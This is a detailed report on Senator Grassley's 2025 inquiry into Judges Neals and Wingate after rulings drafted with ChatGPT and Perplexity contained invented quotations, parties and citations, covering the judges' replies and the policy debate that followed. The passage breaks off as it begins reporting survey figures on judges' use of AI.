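# Senator Grassley's 2025 inquiry into Judges Neals and Wingate over AI-generated errors

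## The two withdrawn rulings, June to August 2025

On October 6, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi. Each had withdrawn a ruling that summer after lawyers found invented quotations, people or facts in it, and Grassley asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) was the cause. Both judges replied later that month that their staff had used AI. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used the chatbot ChatGPT for research, and the Clarke County Tribune reported that Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool.

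Neals and Wingate are judges in district courts, the federal trial courts. Both are Article III judges, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and they hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution. Joe Biden appointed Neals, and Ronald Reagan nominated Wingate in 1985.

### How a ruling reaches the docket

"Chambers" means a judge's office and staff. In a district court, that is usually the judge, an assistant and a few law clerks. A law clerk is a lawyer, often a recent law school graduate, whom the judge employs to research and draft. An intern is a student who works in chambers temporarily, often for a summer.

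When a party asks the court for something, both sides file written arguments. Typically a clerk reads them, researches the law and writes a draft, which the judge then revises. Someone must also check the citations by opening every cited source to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point. The judge signs the final version, and court staff enter it on the docket, the official public list of filings and orders in a case. The ruling then binds the parties, and lawyers in other cases can cite it.

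Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT or Perplexity that writes text in answer to a request. It produces likely sequences of words, so it can generate a properly formatted legal citation whether or not the case exists. A hallucination is false content that a generative AI system presents as fact. In legal writing it may be a nonexistent case, or a real case with an invented quotation or a misstated outcome. Careful cite-checking catches these errors, but it also catches errors caused by human carelessness, which can look much the same, so no one could tell from the errors alone what had happened in either judge's chambers.

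### Neals and the CorMedix opinion

Neals' ruling came in a suit by investors against CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, and six of its executives. The company was seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for DefenCath, an antimicrobial solution that sits in a catheter between uses to reduce infections. Neals (2025), the opinion he eventually issued in August, set out the investors' allegations. They alleged that a 2019 audit report recommended against using CorMedix's chosen manufacturer, the Spanish company ROVI, and warned that it would never pass an FDA inspection. They also alleged that CorMedix did not disclose the audit and misled them about its prospects of approval. The FDA turned the application down twice. The share price fell about 54 percent when the company disclosed the first refusal in March 2021, and about 57 percent on news of the second in August 2022.

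The defendants filed a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a lawsuit early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. Such a motion depends largely on scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. Federal law requires investors to allege facts that support a strong inference of scienter. On June 30, 2025, Neals held that these investors had met that requirement and denied the motion.

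Andrew Lichtman, a partner at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher who represented CorMedix, wrote to Neals on July 22. He wanted to alert the judge to "a series of errors", according to an excerpt in *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog. He did not ask Neals to reconsider the result.

Two of the errors concerned things the defendants had supposedly said. Neals had written that Joseph Todisco, the company's chief executive from May 2022, publicly stated that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". He had also quoted company statements of October 2019 as claiming "all necessary controls and processes" for approval. Lichtman explained that the sources Neals cited contained neither statement, and Senator Grassley's office (2025) later summarized his explanation in its letter to the judge. The nearest real statements in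 Neals' August summary of the complaint are milder. In October 2019 CorMedix claimed in a press release that the FDA was "supportive" of its proposed manufacturing program. In June 2022 someone at a conference asked Todisco whether the company had addressed the FDA's questions appropriately, and he answered "yes, yes". A securities fraud suit is about what the defendants said, so the invented statements made the case against them look stronger than the one the investors had pleaded.

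Neals had also quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions he cited. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* listed five, including "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive" and "classic evidence of scienter". They sound like things a judge in a securities case might write, so a reader who knew the field would have had little reason to question them.

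Neals's worst errors were probably in his citations of three cases for which he reported the opposite of the actual outcome. He described one of them, *Stichting Pensioenfonds Metaal en Techniek v. Verizon Communications*, as a 2021 decision from the Southern District of New York in which access to internal emails and memos supported a finding of scienter. ABA Journal reported that he may have meant a 2025 decision from the District of New Jersey, his own court. The judge in that case granted the motion to dismiss, rejected the plaintiffs' arguments on scienter and did not discuss internal emails or memos.

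Neals got two other New Jersey decisions backwards. He cited *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* (2024) as applying the core operations doctrine, under which a court presumes that executives know about problems with a company's main products. He cited *In re Intelligroup Securities Litigation* (2007) for the view that executives made actionable misstatements when they signed financial certifications while knowing of serious failures in internal controls. In both cases the court dismissed the complaint and refused to draw the inference Neals attributed to it. All three mistakes supported his ruling, because he described cases the company had won as wins for the investors.

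The legal news site Above the Law reported that none of the cited cases seemed to be fictitious and that the legal conclusions had no obvious errors. Both points count somewhat in the opinion's favor. But a misstated holding from a real case is harder to catch than a made-up case, because a search for the name will find the case and only reading the decision will reveal the error.

Other lawyers had relied on the opinion before anyone told Neals about its errors. In another New Jersey suit, *In re Outlook Therapeutics*, investors who accused a different drug company of misleading them submitted the CorMedix ruling as supplemental authority, a new decision they believed supported their case. Defense lawyers from Cooley then pointed out errors in it. Lawyers in the case told the court that the opinion "contains pervasive and material inaccuracies", according to Above the Law, and the investors'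 lawyers told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the submission. All this happened within about three weeks of June 30.

On July 23, the day after Lichtman's letter, Neals wrote in a short order that the opinion and its accompanying order "were entered in error". He directed the clerk of court to remove both from the docket and promised a replacement, but did not say what the error was. When ABA Journal telephoned, a judicial assistant said the court was unable to comment.

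Neals issued a 60-page replacement on August 19, again denying CorMedix's motion to dismiss, so the errors do not appear to have changed the result. In a footnote on page 10, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" on June 30 and had withdrawn it. Grassley was therefore wrong when he complained in October that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. He was right, though, that Neals left out the errors, which included false quotations, and anything he had done about them.

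### Wingate and the Mississippi restraining order

Wingate withdrew his ruling on the same day as Neals, in an unrelated case with much wider public interest. That case concerned House Bill 1193, which Mississippi's legislature passed in April 2025. The law restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools, colleges and universities. One clause, printed by the Magnolia Tribune, bars institutions from maintaining programs, courses or offices that promote DEI or "endorse divisive concepts". A school that fails to correct a first violation within 30 days and then violates the law again loses state funds until it complies (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

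A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued on June 9, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Mississippi and the Mississippi Center for Justice. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, named for Lynn Fitch, the state's attorney general, they argued that the law violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments. Wingate heard the two sides on June 24, according to Our Tupelo's *Federal judge temporarily blocks Mississippi's new DEI ban*, and on Sunday, July 20, he granted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that blocked enforcement of the law until the court could hear more. It was to last 14 days. The plaintiffs also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the lawsuit proceeded, and Wingate set a hearing on that for August 5.

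Of the 12 plaintiffs Wingate named in his ruling, 11 had never been plaintiffs in the case, according to a motion by the state's lawyers quoted in Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'*. The 11 included the Mississippi Library Association, the voting group Mississippi Votes and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. Wingate also listed two defendants whom nobody had sued, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education.

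Wingate also misquoted the law he was blocking, attributing to House Bill 1193 four phrases that its text does not contain: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". A reader would have thought the legislature had banned critical race theory by name. The misquotations concerned the substance of the dispute, because the plaintiffs' constitutional challenge depended on what the statute forbids teachers to say.

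Wingate relied on sworn declarations from Brandy Williams, Leslie-Burl McLemore, Rhea Bishop and Natalie Collier, none of whom had given one in the case. The exhibit numbers he cited were real, but Mehta found in *District Judge's Order Reeks of AI* that the exhibit cited as Williams' declaration was by Carmen Dunn. The other three exhibits were declarations by Barbara Phillips, D'Andra Orey and Cliff Johnson. The appeals court that later took the case away from Wingate said the four people Wingate had named "may not even exist", as quoted by Robinson (2026) in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

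Wingate also stated that Jackson State University, Alcorn State University and Hinds Community College had already ended DEI offices and programs because of the law. He cited the plaintiffs' complaint, which does not contain that claim. Nothing in the record supported his statement that Jackson State had instructed faculty not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism. The law may well have affected campuses, and Duke Law's *Mississippi Association of Educators v. Board of Trustees* describes several effects, including Jackson State's decision to stop funding an educational institute. But a judge has to decide on the evidence the parties have presented, which did not include these claims.

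Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors in Wingate's order. On July 22, the attorney general's office, in consultation with the plaintiffs, filed a motion to clarify or correct it, according to *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025). The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion, and the state did not ask Wingate to lift the restraining order.

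On July 23 Wingate replaced the original on the docket with a corrected version, without explanation. The new version was stamped as filed on July 20, although he had signed it on July 22, as ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* noted. Anyone who checked the docket afterwards would have taken it for the original.

Wingate's corrected order still contained a false citation, to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and neighboring states. In *AI ruling?*, the July 28 Mississippi Today report that brought the errors to public notice, Vance and Bose (2025) wrote that they could not find the case. The appeals court confirmed in 2026 that it does not exist. The state's summary of the errors, as Law&Crime quoted it, covered parties,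 allegations, statutory language and declarations, but not case citations. Chambers appear to have corrected the errors the lawyers listed without checking the rest of the order.

The attorney general's office went back to Wingate on July 28, this time asking him to restore the original order to the docket and explain how the errors had got there. Its lawyers expected an appeal and argued that the Fifth Circuit, which would hear it, would need "a complete and accurate record" (Vance and Bose, 2025, *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*). The lawyers attached a copy of the original order to the motion, and it is the only copy of the July 20 text left on the docket.

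Wingate refused on August 1, writing, "No further explanation is warranted." He relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to correct clerical mistakes and errors "arising from oversight or omission". He also relied on Fifth Circuit decisions that let judges fix inadvertent errors without changing the substance of a ruling. He added that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the order.

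The last point is partly fair, since the outcome had stayed the same and the state had accepted that for the time being. The word "clerical" is much harder to defend, because it describes mistakes like a misspelled name or a wrong date. Wingate had given examples of the law's existing effects as part of his reason for siding with the plaintiffs, according to WTOP's *Mississippi judge pauses the state's ban on DEI programs in schools* (2025), an Associated Press story published before anyone had reported the errors. At least some of that reasoning rested on events that nobody had alleged or proved.

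The silent replacement also caused practical harm. WTOP had reported the claim about Jackson State's faculty as a finding of the court. In August, weeks after Wingate withdrew the order, the Magnolia Tribune still reported that the three institutions had discontinued their DEI programs, and attributed the claim to the plaintiffs.

### What the public knew about AI by August

People quickly suspected AI because courts had been punishing lawyers for the same kind of error. That July, a federal judge in Colorado fined two attorneys thousands of dollars over a mistake-ridden filing they had written with AI, and a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations. But in the filings that listed the errors, neither Lichtman nor the Mississippi attorney general's office accused a judge of using AI.

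In Wingate's case there was no direct evidence of AI use. He did not answer Mississippi Today's repeated questions about whether he or his staff had used it. Christina Frohock, a University of Miami law professor who studies the dangers of AI for the legal system, was reluctant to attribute the errors to it. Ben Cooper, who studies AI at the University of Mississippi School of Law, said details that "sounded real but weren't actually real" were the hallmark of somebody in chambers using AI. "But I can't prove it," he said, "and I don't know that anyone can." Frohock thought an explanation was unlikely unless an appeals court demanded one, because lawyers have no power to make a judge explain such errors, though a judge can require it of them.

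The public knew slightly more about Neals' ruling. Reuters, in coverage that Grassley's office later quoted, cited an unnamed "person familiar with the matter" who said that "a temporary assistant" had used an AI platform in work on the CorMedix decision, and that the opinion had gone out by accident before a review could catch the errors. This account came from a single anonymous source, and it was convenient for the judge because it blamed a short-term helper and a procedural slip. In his August 19 footnote, Neals also said that a draft had been issued inadvertently, but he did not mention AI.

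## Grassley's questions and the judges' answers, October 2025

### The letters of October 6

Grassley asked both judges directly about AI, which the lawyers in the two cases had not done when they listed errors in their filings. On October 6 he sent each judge a four-page letter requesting written answers by October 13. Grassley (2025) cited the Judiciary Committee's "broad oversight and legislative jurisdiction" over court proceedings, the federal courts and federal judges in his letter to Neals, and he used the same words to Wingate. Bose and Vance (2025) reported in *US Senate Chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain* that the letters were a general oversight inquiry and not a subpoena, so they did not compel either judge to reply.

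Grassley argued that judges should meet at least the standard of "integrity, candor, and factual accuracy" that applies to lawyers, and that Article III judges should meet a higher one because their rulings bind the people who appear before them. In footnotes he listed what courts had done to lawyers over AI errors. One lawyer had to pay $5,000 for a motion with eight citations to nonexistent cases, and another, in Massachusetts, had to pay $2,000. A federal judge in Arkansas had ordered a lawyer to describe any use of AI under penalty of perjury. Grassley's argument is hard to fault on fairness. Lawyers cannot punish judges for false citations as judges can punish them, which is partly why the questions came from a senator.

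He put eight questions to both men:

- Did the judge or his staff use generative AI, or any automated drafting or research tool, on either version of the ruling? If so, which tool, which version of it, and how?
- Did anyone enter sealed, confidential or other non-public case information into such a tool?
- What drafting and checking did people do before the first version went out, including the judge himself?
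- What caused each misstatement the lawyers had identified, and why did nobody catch it?
- Why did the judge remove the original from the docket, and would he put it back?
- Why did the replacement not mention the original or carry the label "CORRECTED"?
- What had the judge changed in chambers since, including how he preserved records?
- Did he allow litigants to use AI in their filings?

Wingate had called his errors "clerical" when he refused to explain them on August 1. In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) objected to that word, writing that the errors did not look like "simple slips of the pen". Grassley also asked only Wingate a ninth question, about how the judge distinguished his errors from the false citations in another case on his docket, *Lewis v. Entergy Mississippi*.

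### The lawyer in *Lewis v. Entergy*

Blake Lewis filed an employment civil rights suit against the power company Entergy Mississippi in May 2025. PacerMonitor (2025), a website that tracks court dockets, lists Wingate as the judge and Andrew Harris as the magistrate judge. Magistrate judges handle much of the preliminary work in district courts and, unlike Article III judges, serve fixed terms.

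Lewis' lawyer filed a brief that August opposing Entergy's request to put part of the case on hold. Harris could not find two of the cases cited in it, and he described his searches in the *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025). He tried Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law, and then two others. The citation for *Matherne v. Cytec Corp.* led to a criminal appeal over student loan fraud. One of the two citations for *Von Drake v. National Security Agency* led to a one-sentence ruling from a Texas state court. A third case, *Fujita v. United States*, was real, but the lawyer wrote that the Fifth Circuit had upheld a refusal to pause a case, when it had upheld the pause. Neals also got case outcomes backwards three times in the CorMedix opinion.

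Harris suspected that the lawyer had not properly checked text from a generative AI system. On September 3 he ordered whoever had signed the brief to explain the citations by September 12, in a declaration under penalty of perjury, and to show why the court should not impose sanctions.

Grassley slightly overstated the contrast. Harris, not Wingate, wrote the order, a month after Wingate had refused to explain his own errors. Grassley also told Wingate that the lawyer had to describe steps to prevent a repeat, which Harris had not asked for. The comparison shows that Wingate's court demanded a sworn explanation from a lawyer for errors much like those Wingate had declined to discuss, but it does not prove that Wingate personally held a lawyer to a rule he would not follow.

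Another magistrate judge there, Bradley Rath, took a similar position two weeks later with a plaintiff who had no lawyer. He warned her that fake legal opinions waste the court's time and break the rules even if AI did not produce them, according to a list of court orders on AI kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Neals' reply

Both judges missed the deadline by about a week. They addressed their letters to Judge Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, rather than to Grassley. Neals wrote on October 20 and Wingate on October 21. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) forwarded both letters to Grassley with its own letter, dated October 21.

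Neals confirmed what an anonymous source had told Reuters that summer. The "temporary assistant" was a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix decision, without permission and without telling anyone. Neals wrote that his chambers already prohibited using generative AI to research or draft opinions, though he had only told staff this verbally. The intern's law school also had a policy against it, and later told him that the student had broken that policy. Neals said he had taken "immediate and appropriate action" over the intern's conduct, but did not say what the action was.

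Legal research with ChatGPT would explain most of the errors in the June opinion. A student who asked it for cases on scienter could easily have received invented quotations and descriptions of dismissed complaints as successful. Such research is a poor explanation for the two statements that Neals wrongly attributed to CorMedix and its chief executive. Those should have come from the investors' complaint, and looking up law would not normally change what a party had said. Either the intern used ChatGPT for more than research or somebody made those mistakes another way. Neals did not discuss these two errors.

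He also called the episode "unforeseeable", which is odd because he already had a rule against the conduct that caused it. He wrote that withdrawing the opinion quickly had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That may be right, but investors in another New Jersey case had submitted the opinion to support their arguments before he withdrew it.

### Wingate's reply

In Mississippi, a law clerk, not an intern, used AI. Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk had used Perplexity only as a "foundational drafting assistant", to compile public information from the docket. He did not say whether chambers had any rule about AI at the time, or whether he knew what the clerk was doing. Like Neals, he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct. It is unclear whether he thought the clerk's mistake was using Perplexity, failing to check its output, or releasing the draft.

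Wingate's description of the task does not fit the errors very well. A summary of a docket should name the people on it, but his order named plaintiffs and declarants who were not in the case. It also misquoted the statute. If the clerk gave Perplexity the actual filings, the software replaced real names with false ones. If the clerk only asked it about the lawsuit, it may have filled the gaps from the web or made things up. These failures have different remedies, and Wingate did not say which had occurred.

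Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant mistakes caused by "a failure to confirm the accuracy of certain information", as opposed to errors in the legal reasoning or the result. This is much broader than the usual meaning. By his definition, at least some of the false citations in *Lewis* might also be clerical, because the lawyer had, at the least, failed to confirm their accuracy. Grassley had asked him to explain the difference between the two cases, but Wingate did not mention *Lewis*.

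### The unreviewed draft

Each judge replied that his chambers normally puts every opinion through several levels of review, but that the one in question was "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process". Each added, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed."

The sentences match word for word, and so do several others, including most of a footnote about cite-checking software. The letters are dated one day apart and went to the same office. Probably someone gave both judges suggested wording, or one judge worked from the other's letter. The shared wording does not make the account false, and Reuters' source had described the CorMedix opinion in much the same way in the summer. But the replies should not count as independent reports of the same accident.

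More seriously, neither judge explained how an early draft reached the docket when a judge ordinarily has to sign a ruling first. Grassley had asked each judge what review he performed himself, but neither said whether he had read or signed the version that was issued. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight", and Neals called it "human error", without saying whose.

In Wingate's case there is also some evidence against the explanation. He wrote that chambers had posted a draft "instead of a final one". If a properly reviewed final order existed, he could have docketed it on July 23, but the order he docketed that day still cited the nonexistent *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Either the replacement had not gone through the standard review, or the review missed an invented case, which is about the easiest error for a cite-checker to find. Wingate did not mention *Cousins*.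 Grassley had not named it in his questions, although he cited the newspaper report that revealed it.

Wingate's letter contains one possible reason. He wrote that "the law clerk" entered the July 23 text order and updated the docket, and he identified no other clerk. If he meant the clerk who had used Perplexity, the person responsible for the bad draft also helped correct the error.

### What the judges did not answer

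Each judge replied in about two pages and answered several questions vaguely or not at all. Grassley asked for the cause of each misstatement, but each judge gave one general cause for all of them. They named the AI tools but not the versions. They also did not say outright whether anyone had used generative AI on the replacement rulings, although Grassley had asked about both the original and replacement rulings in his first question.

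In nearly identical footnotes, Neals and Wingate disclosed that the vendor of their cite-checking tool builds AI into it, and said that law clerks verify the tool's work. Neither judge named the vendor. If chambers ran the replacement rulings through the usual checks, those probably involved some kind of AI too. It may not have been generative AI, but Grassley had also asked about automated research tools, so even an honest "no" about AI use in the replacements would have needed some qualification.

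The judges were more definite about confidential information. Neals wrote that the intern had no access to any, and Wingate wrote that the clerk had entered none. Each statement covers only one person, although Grassley had asked about everyone in chambers. Both must also refer to the parties' confidential information rather than the court's, because a ruling is itself confidential until the judge issues it, and anyone helping to write it has access to nonpublic information.

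Wingate refused to restore the original order to the docket. Neals was less direct, but he wrote that the court would keep the June opinion only as its record-retention rules required and would not use it for any other purpose. Both said they did not want people, especially litigants without lawyers, to rely on a flawed ruling. This worry is reasonable, since the CorMedix opinion had already misled lawyers. But a court can leave a withdrawn opinion on the docket with a clear warning on its first page, and neither judge explained why that would not have been enough.

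The judges also claimed to have been transparent. Neals has the better case, since he announced in his July 23 order that he had removed the opinion, though he didn't say what was wrong with it. Wingate wrote that chambers had updated the July 20 docket entry to show the replacement. That update would have informed anyone who read the entry, but not someone who opened only the new order, which carried a July 20 filing stamp, as ABA Journal had reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee's October 6 press release, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, called the new order "backdated". Wingate did not address the stamp, and on the missing "CORRECTED" label he answered only that no policy required one.

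As for litigants, neither judge had any rule about their use of AI. Wingate added that his district had not adopted one either.

### The promised changes

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. It applies to all law clerks and interns until the Administrative Office adopts permanent rules, and it is stricter than the office's interim guidance, which allows some use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes it as a ban on using AI to draft opinions and orders. Neals' own account also includes legal research, which is what the intern used ChatGPT for.

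A written rule is easier to enforce than a spoken one, but it does not help detect violations. By Neals' account, the intern had already ignored two policies, and a third might not have made much difference. The ban's scope is also unclear. Neals distinguished generative AI from ordinary research tools in which AI features are now unavoidable, but he did not explain how a clerk should treat a research database that can generate case summaries.

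He also promised to strengthen his "multi-level opinion review policy" but gave no details. By his own account, the June opinion never went through the existing review. Adding another level would not stop someone from docketing a draft that had skipped review. A rule barring court staff from docketing anything without the judge's written approval of that exact version would address the problem more directly, but neither judge announced one.

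Wingate's changes are more specific. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. He announced no ban on AI in his letter, so nothing in it would prevent a clerk from using Perplexity again.

The printing rule should reliably catch a case like *Cousins*, since nobody can print a case that does not exist. It also makes a false quotation or a reversed outcome easy to catch, if someone reads the printout. It would therefore have been very useful in Neals' chambers, where the worst errors were about real cases, but it would have done little about most of Wingate's own errors. A checker can find the wrong plaintiffs, the invented statutory phrases and the absent declarants only by comparing the draft with the complaint, the text of House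 Bill 1193 and the exhibits. The second clerk might well do that, but Wingate did not say the review must include it.

Using both judges' measures would be better than using either set alone. Neals tried to keep AI-generated errors out of drafts, while Wingate tried to find errors already in them, which also works on mistakes people make without AI. Both sets of measures depend on staff following procedure, and both judges said the problems in their chambers began when staff failed to do so.

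### Errors in Grassley's letters

Grassley also made mistakes. The most important was his claim that the August 19 opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, because he based one of his eight questions to Neals on it. Footnote 13 of the opinion disclosed the withdrawal. Neals (2025) quoted the footnote in full in his reply and said he had included it "in the interests of candor and accuracy". Grassley was right that the opinion did not mention the errors and had no "CORRECTED" label, and Neals did not respond to either point.

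Grassley also told Wingate that the judge had replaced his order after "media scrutiny". The earliest press report Grassley cited on the order is from July 28, five days after the replacement, so the lawyers' motion prompted the correction. Grassley also quoted the Fifth Circuit as saying that AI "does not excuse carelessness", but his footnote cites a Bloomberg Law news story about Neals' opinion, not a court decision.

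Other slips are trivial. One of Grassley's footnotes lists Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case, and two misspell the name of the lawyer who reported the errors. In his reply, Wingate twice gave the wrong number for his own case.

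## Reaction in Congress and the courts, October 2025 to November 2026

### Grassley's release and speech

Grassley published both replies on October 23, 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, he said "Honesty is always the best policy" and commended Neals and Wingate for acknowledging their mistakes. He did not mention the questions they had left unanswered. He also said the courts as a whole needed "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies and guidelines". On X, he mocked judges for using AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025).

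Four days later, on October 27, Grassley spoke about the two cases on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, 2025). He was much harsher there than in the release. In the prepared text, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he called the errors "obviously reckless" and the lack of transparency "breathtaking". He accepted that an intern and a law clerk had caused the errors, but said this "ultimately doesn't matter". He argued that "the buck stops with" judges because their names are on their orders, just as a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal for a bad brief that carries the lawyer's name.

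The principle is sound, and it answers much of what the judges had written, which focused on what their staff did. But the committee introduced the speech by describing the rulings as orders "that the judges approved". Neither judge had admitted approving them. Each had said that a draft was released before the usual review, without saying whether he had read or signed it. The committee may have had unpublished evidence, but more likely it worded the sentence loosely and so assumed an answer to the biggest question the judges had left open.

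Grassley also worried about people with fewer resources. Both cases involved "sophisticated parties" who could push back, he said, and if the same thing had happened to a poor person or someone without a lawyer, "the truth may never have come to light". The two cases support his point, because the errors were reported by the losing side's lawyers, a partner at a large firm in one case and a state attorney general's office in the other. A winning party has less reason to look for mistakes in the ruling. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals in 2025. Judge Sidney Thomas gave that figure in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's account of a Reuters story.

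Grassley ended by calling on every judge to adopt formal measures against the misuse of AI, and on the Administrative Office and the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' national policymaking body, to produce guidance quickly. "I am watching," he said, warning that Congress would "step in" if the courts did not fix the problem, though he did not say how. The only reform he praised came from Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York, who had begun requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had personally reviewed their filings. Such a rule applies only to lawyers, so it would not have prevented either faulty ruling. Grassley seems to have recognized this, since he urged judges to hold themselves to the standard they set for litigants.

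Grassley corrected one point from his letters, now saying accurately that a magistrate judge had rebuked a lawyer over AI in a case assigned to either Neals or Wingate. He repeated his Fifth Circuit quotation, again without naming a case.

Democrats on the committee are not known to have commented publicly on the replies. The Administrative Office sent its letter about AI to both Grassley and Richard Durbin, a Democratic senator, so the inquiry reached both parties. Grassley is not known to have followed up his warning with a hearing, bill or letter to judges.

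### The Administrative Office's letter

The four-page letter that Judge Conrad sent with the two replies (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025) gave the fullest public account of what the office had told judges about AI. Earlier that year, Conrad had set up an advisory task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff. The task force wrote the interim guidance that went to all federal courts on July 31.

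According to Conrad's summary, the guidance warned against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and urged "extreme caution" in using it on novel legal questions. It recommended that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and reminded judges and staff that they are accountable for work done with AI. On disclosure, it recommended only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. It also encouraged each court to consider which tasks its approved tools may do.

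Conrad called the guidance "general, non-technical suggestions", intended for temporary use while the courts developed something more permanent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that the courts declined to share the guidance itself, so outsiders have had to rely on his summary.

Both judges had issued and withdrawn their rulings by July 31, before the guidance came out, so neither judge's staff can have ignored it. However, Conrad wrote that his office had been warning the courts since 2024 about the dangers of AI tools, including for judicial opinions.

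The judges' conduct after July 31 is a better test of the guidance. Wingate refused to explain his errors the next day, and Neals did not mention AI in his August 19 footnote. When either judge learned that his staff had used AI is not known. But even a judge who knew could have stayed silent and still followed the guidance, as long as he had first considered whether to disclose it. The advice on verification is firmer, but it does not help when chambers issue a draft without reviewing it.

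Conrad also said his office knew "anecdotally" of judges who had acted over court filings in which AI use was in question, but did not "systematically track such activity at the national level". It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it. These remarks were about filings by lawyers and litigants. Conrad gave no count of AI errors in judges' own rulings and did not suggest that anyone keeps one. It is therefore impossible to say whether such rulings are rare or whether the two that summer were just the ones that good lawyers happened to catch.

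Conrad was also more forthcoming about lawyers than about judges. He listed what a judge can do about a lawyer's false filing, including imposing sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, holding the lawyer in contempt, and referring the lawyer to state disciplinary authorities. He described nothing comparable for a false ruling and did not mention that anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge.

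### The argument over Neals' ban

Much of the professional commentary was about Neals' decision to ban generative AI in his chambers, and the people who use the technology most thought he had overreacted. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in Southern California, told Bloomberg Law that "the best approach is to run towards technology, not away from it." Goddard uses AI for routine tasks and first drafts of orders, and trains other judges on it. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School in New Jersey, called bans on interns' use a "knee-jerk reaction" and said it was better to teach students when to use the tools.

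Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page ruling with findings of fact and conclusions of law in the usual way and noted how long it took. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public filings. He estimated that with such tools the parties could have had a ruling in two months instead of ten. He lets his staff use AI, but they must clear any new tool with him and check everything it generates through Westlaw or Lexis.

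Cutting ten months to two would matter to people waiting for a ruling. But that is one judge's estimate from one case, and he already knew the record thoroughly when he assessed the AI's draft. He also used the AI to draft findings of fact, whereas the intern in Neals' chambers used ChatGPT for legal research.

The critics have a stronger case when they question whether a ban works. Neals already had one, and the intern broke it. Goddard plausibly suggested that this could happen again because students now learn to write with generative AI and "may come into your chambers thinking that's fine". Training would help with that, but it wouldn't stop chambers from docketing unreviewed drafts, a problem that people debating whether to ban or embrace AI mostly overlooked.

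Several law school deans saw lessons in the affair for their own schools. Stefanie Lindquist of Washington University called it "a wake-up call for law schools". Austen Parrish of the University of California, Irvine, said that guidance across the country was "all over the place", with courts nervous about staff relying on AI while law firms wanted students to rely on it.

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, said in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that when lawyers make mistakes, a court can sanction them or dismiss the pleading, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law." This slightly overstates the effect of a district court's rulings, which do not bind other judges, but investors in another New Jersey suit had cited the CorMedix opinion within weeks. The magazine also mentioned a Georgia divorce decree that a state appeals court overturned because the trial judge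 had relied on fake case law. Schlegel, four other judges and a computer science professor wrote guidelines to help judges use AI responsibly.

Grassley wanted binding rules, but his position was less absolute than some coverage suggested. Broadband Breakfast reported that he wanted courts to "prohibit machines from writing the law". In his speech, he said AI "may have some role in preliminary legal research", which is more than Neals now permits. Although he complained that some judges think accountability "runs only one way", he proposed no penalty for either judge.

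### How many federal judges use AI

In spring 2026, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, which reported a survey run from Northwestern University. They drew a random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each type represented in proportion. They emailed the questions at the start of December 2025, about five weeks after Grassley's speech, and closed the survey on December 19 with 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3 percent.

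Just over 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Regular use was much less common:

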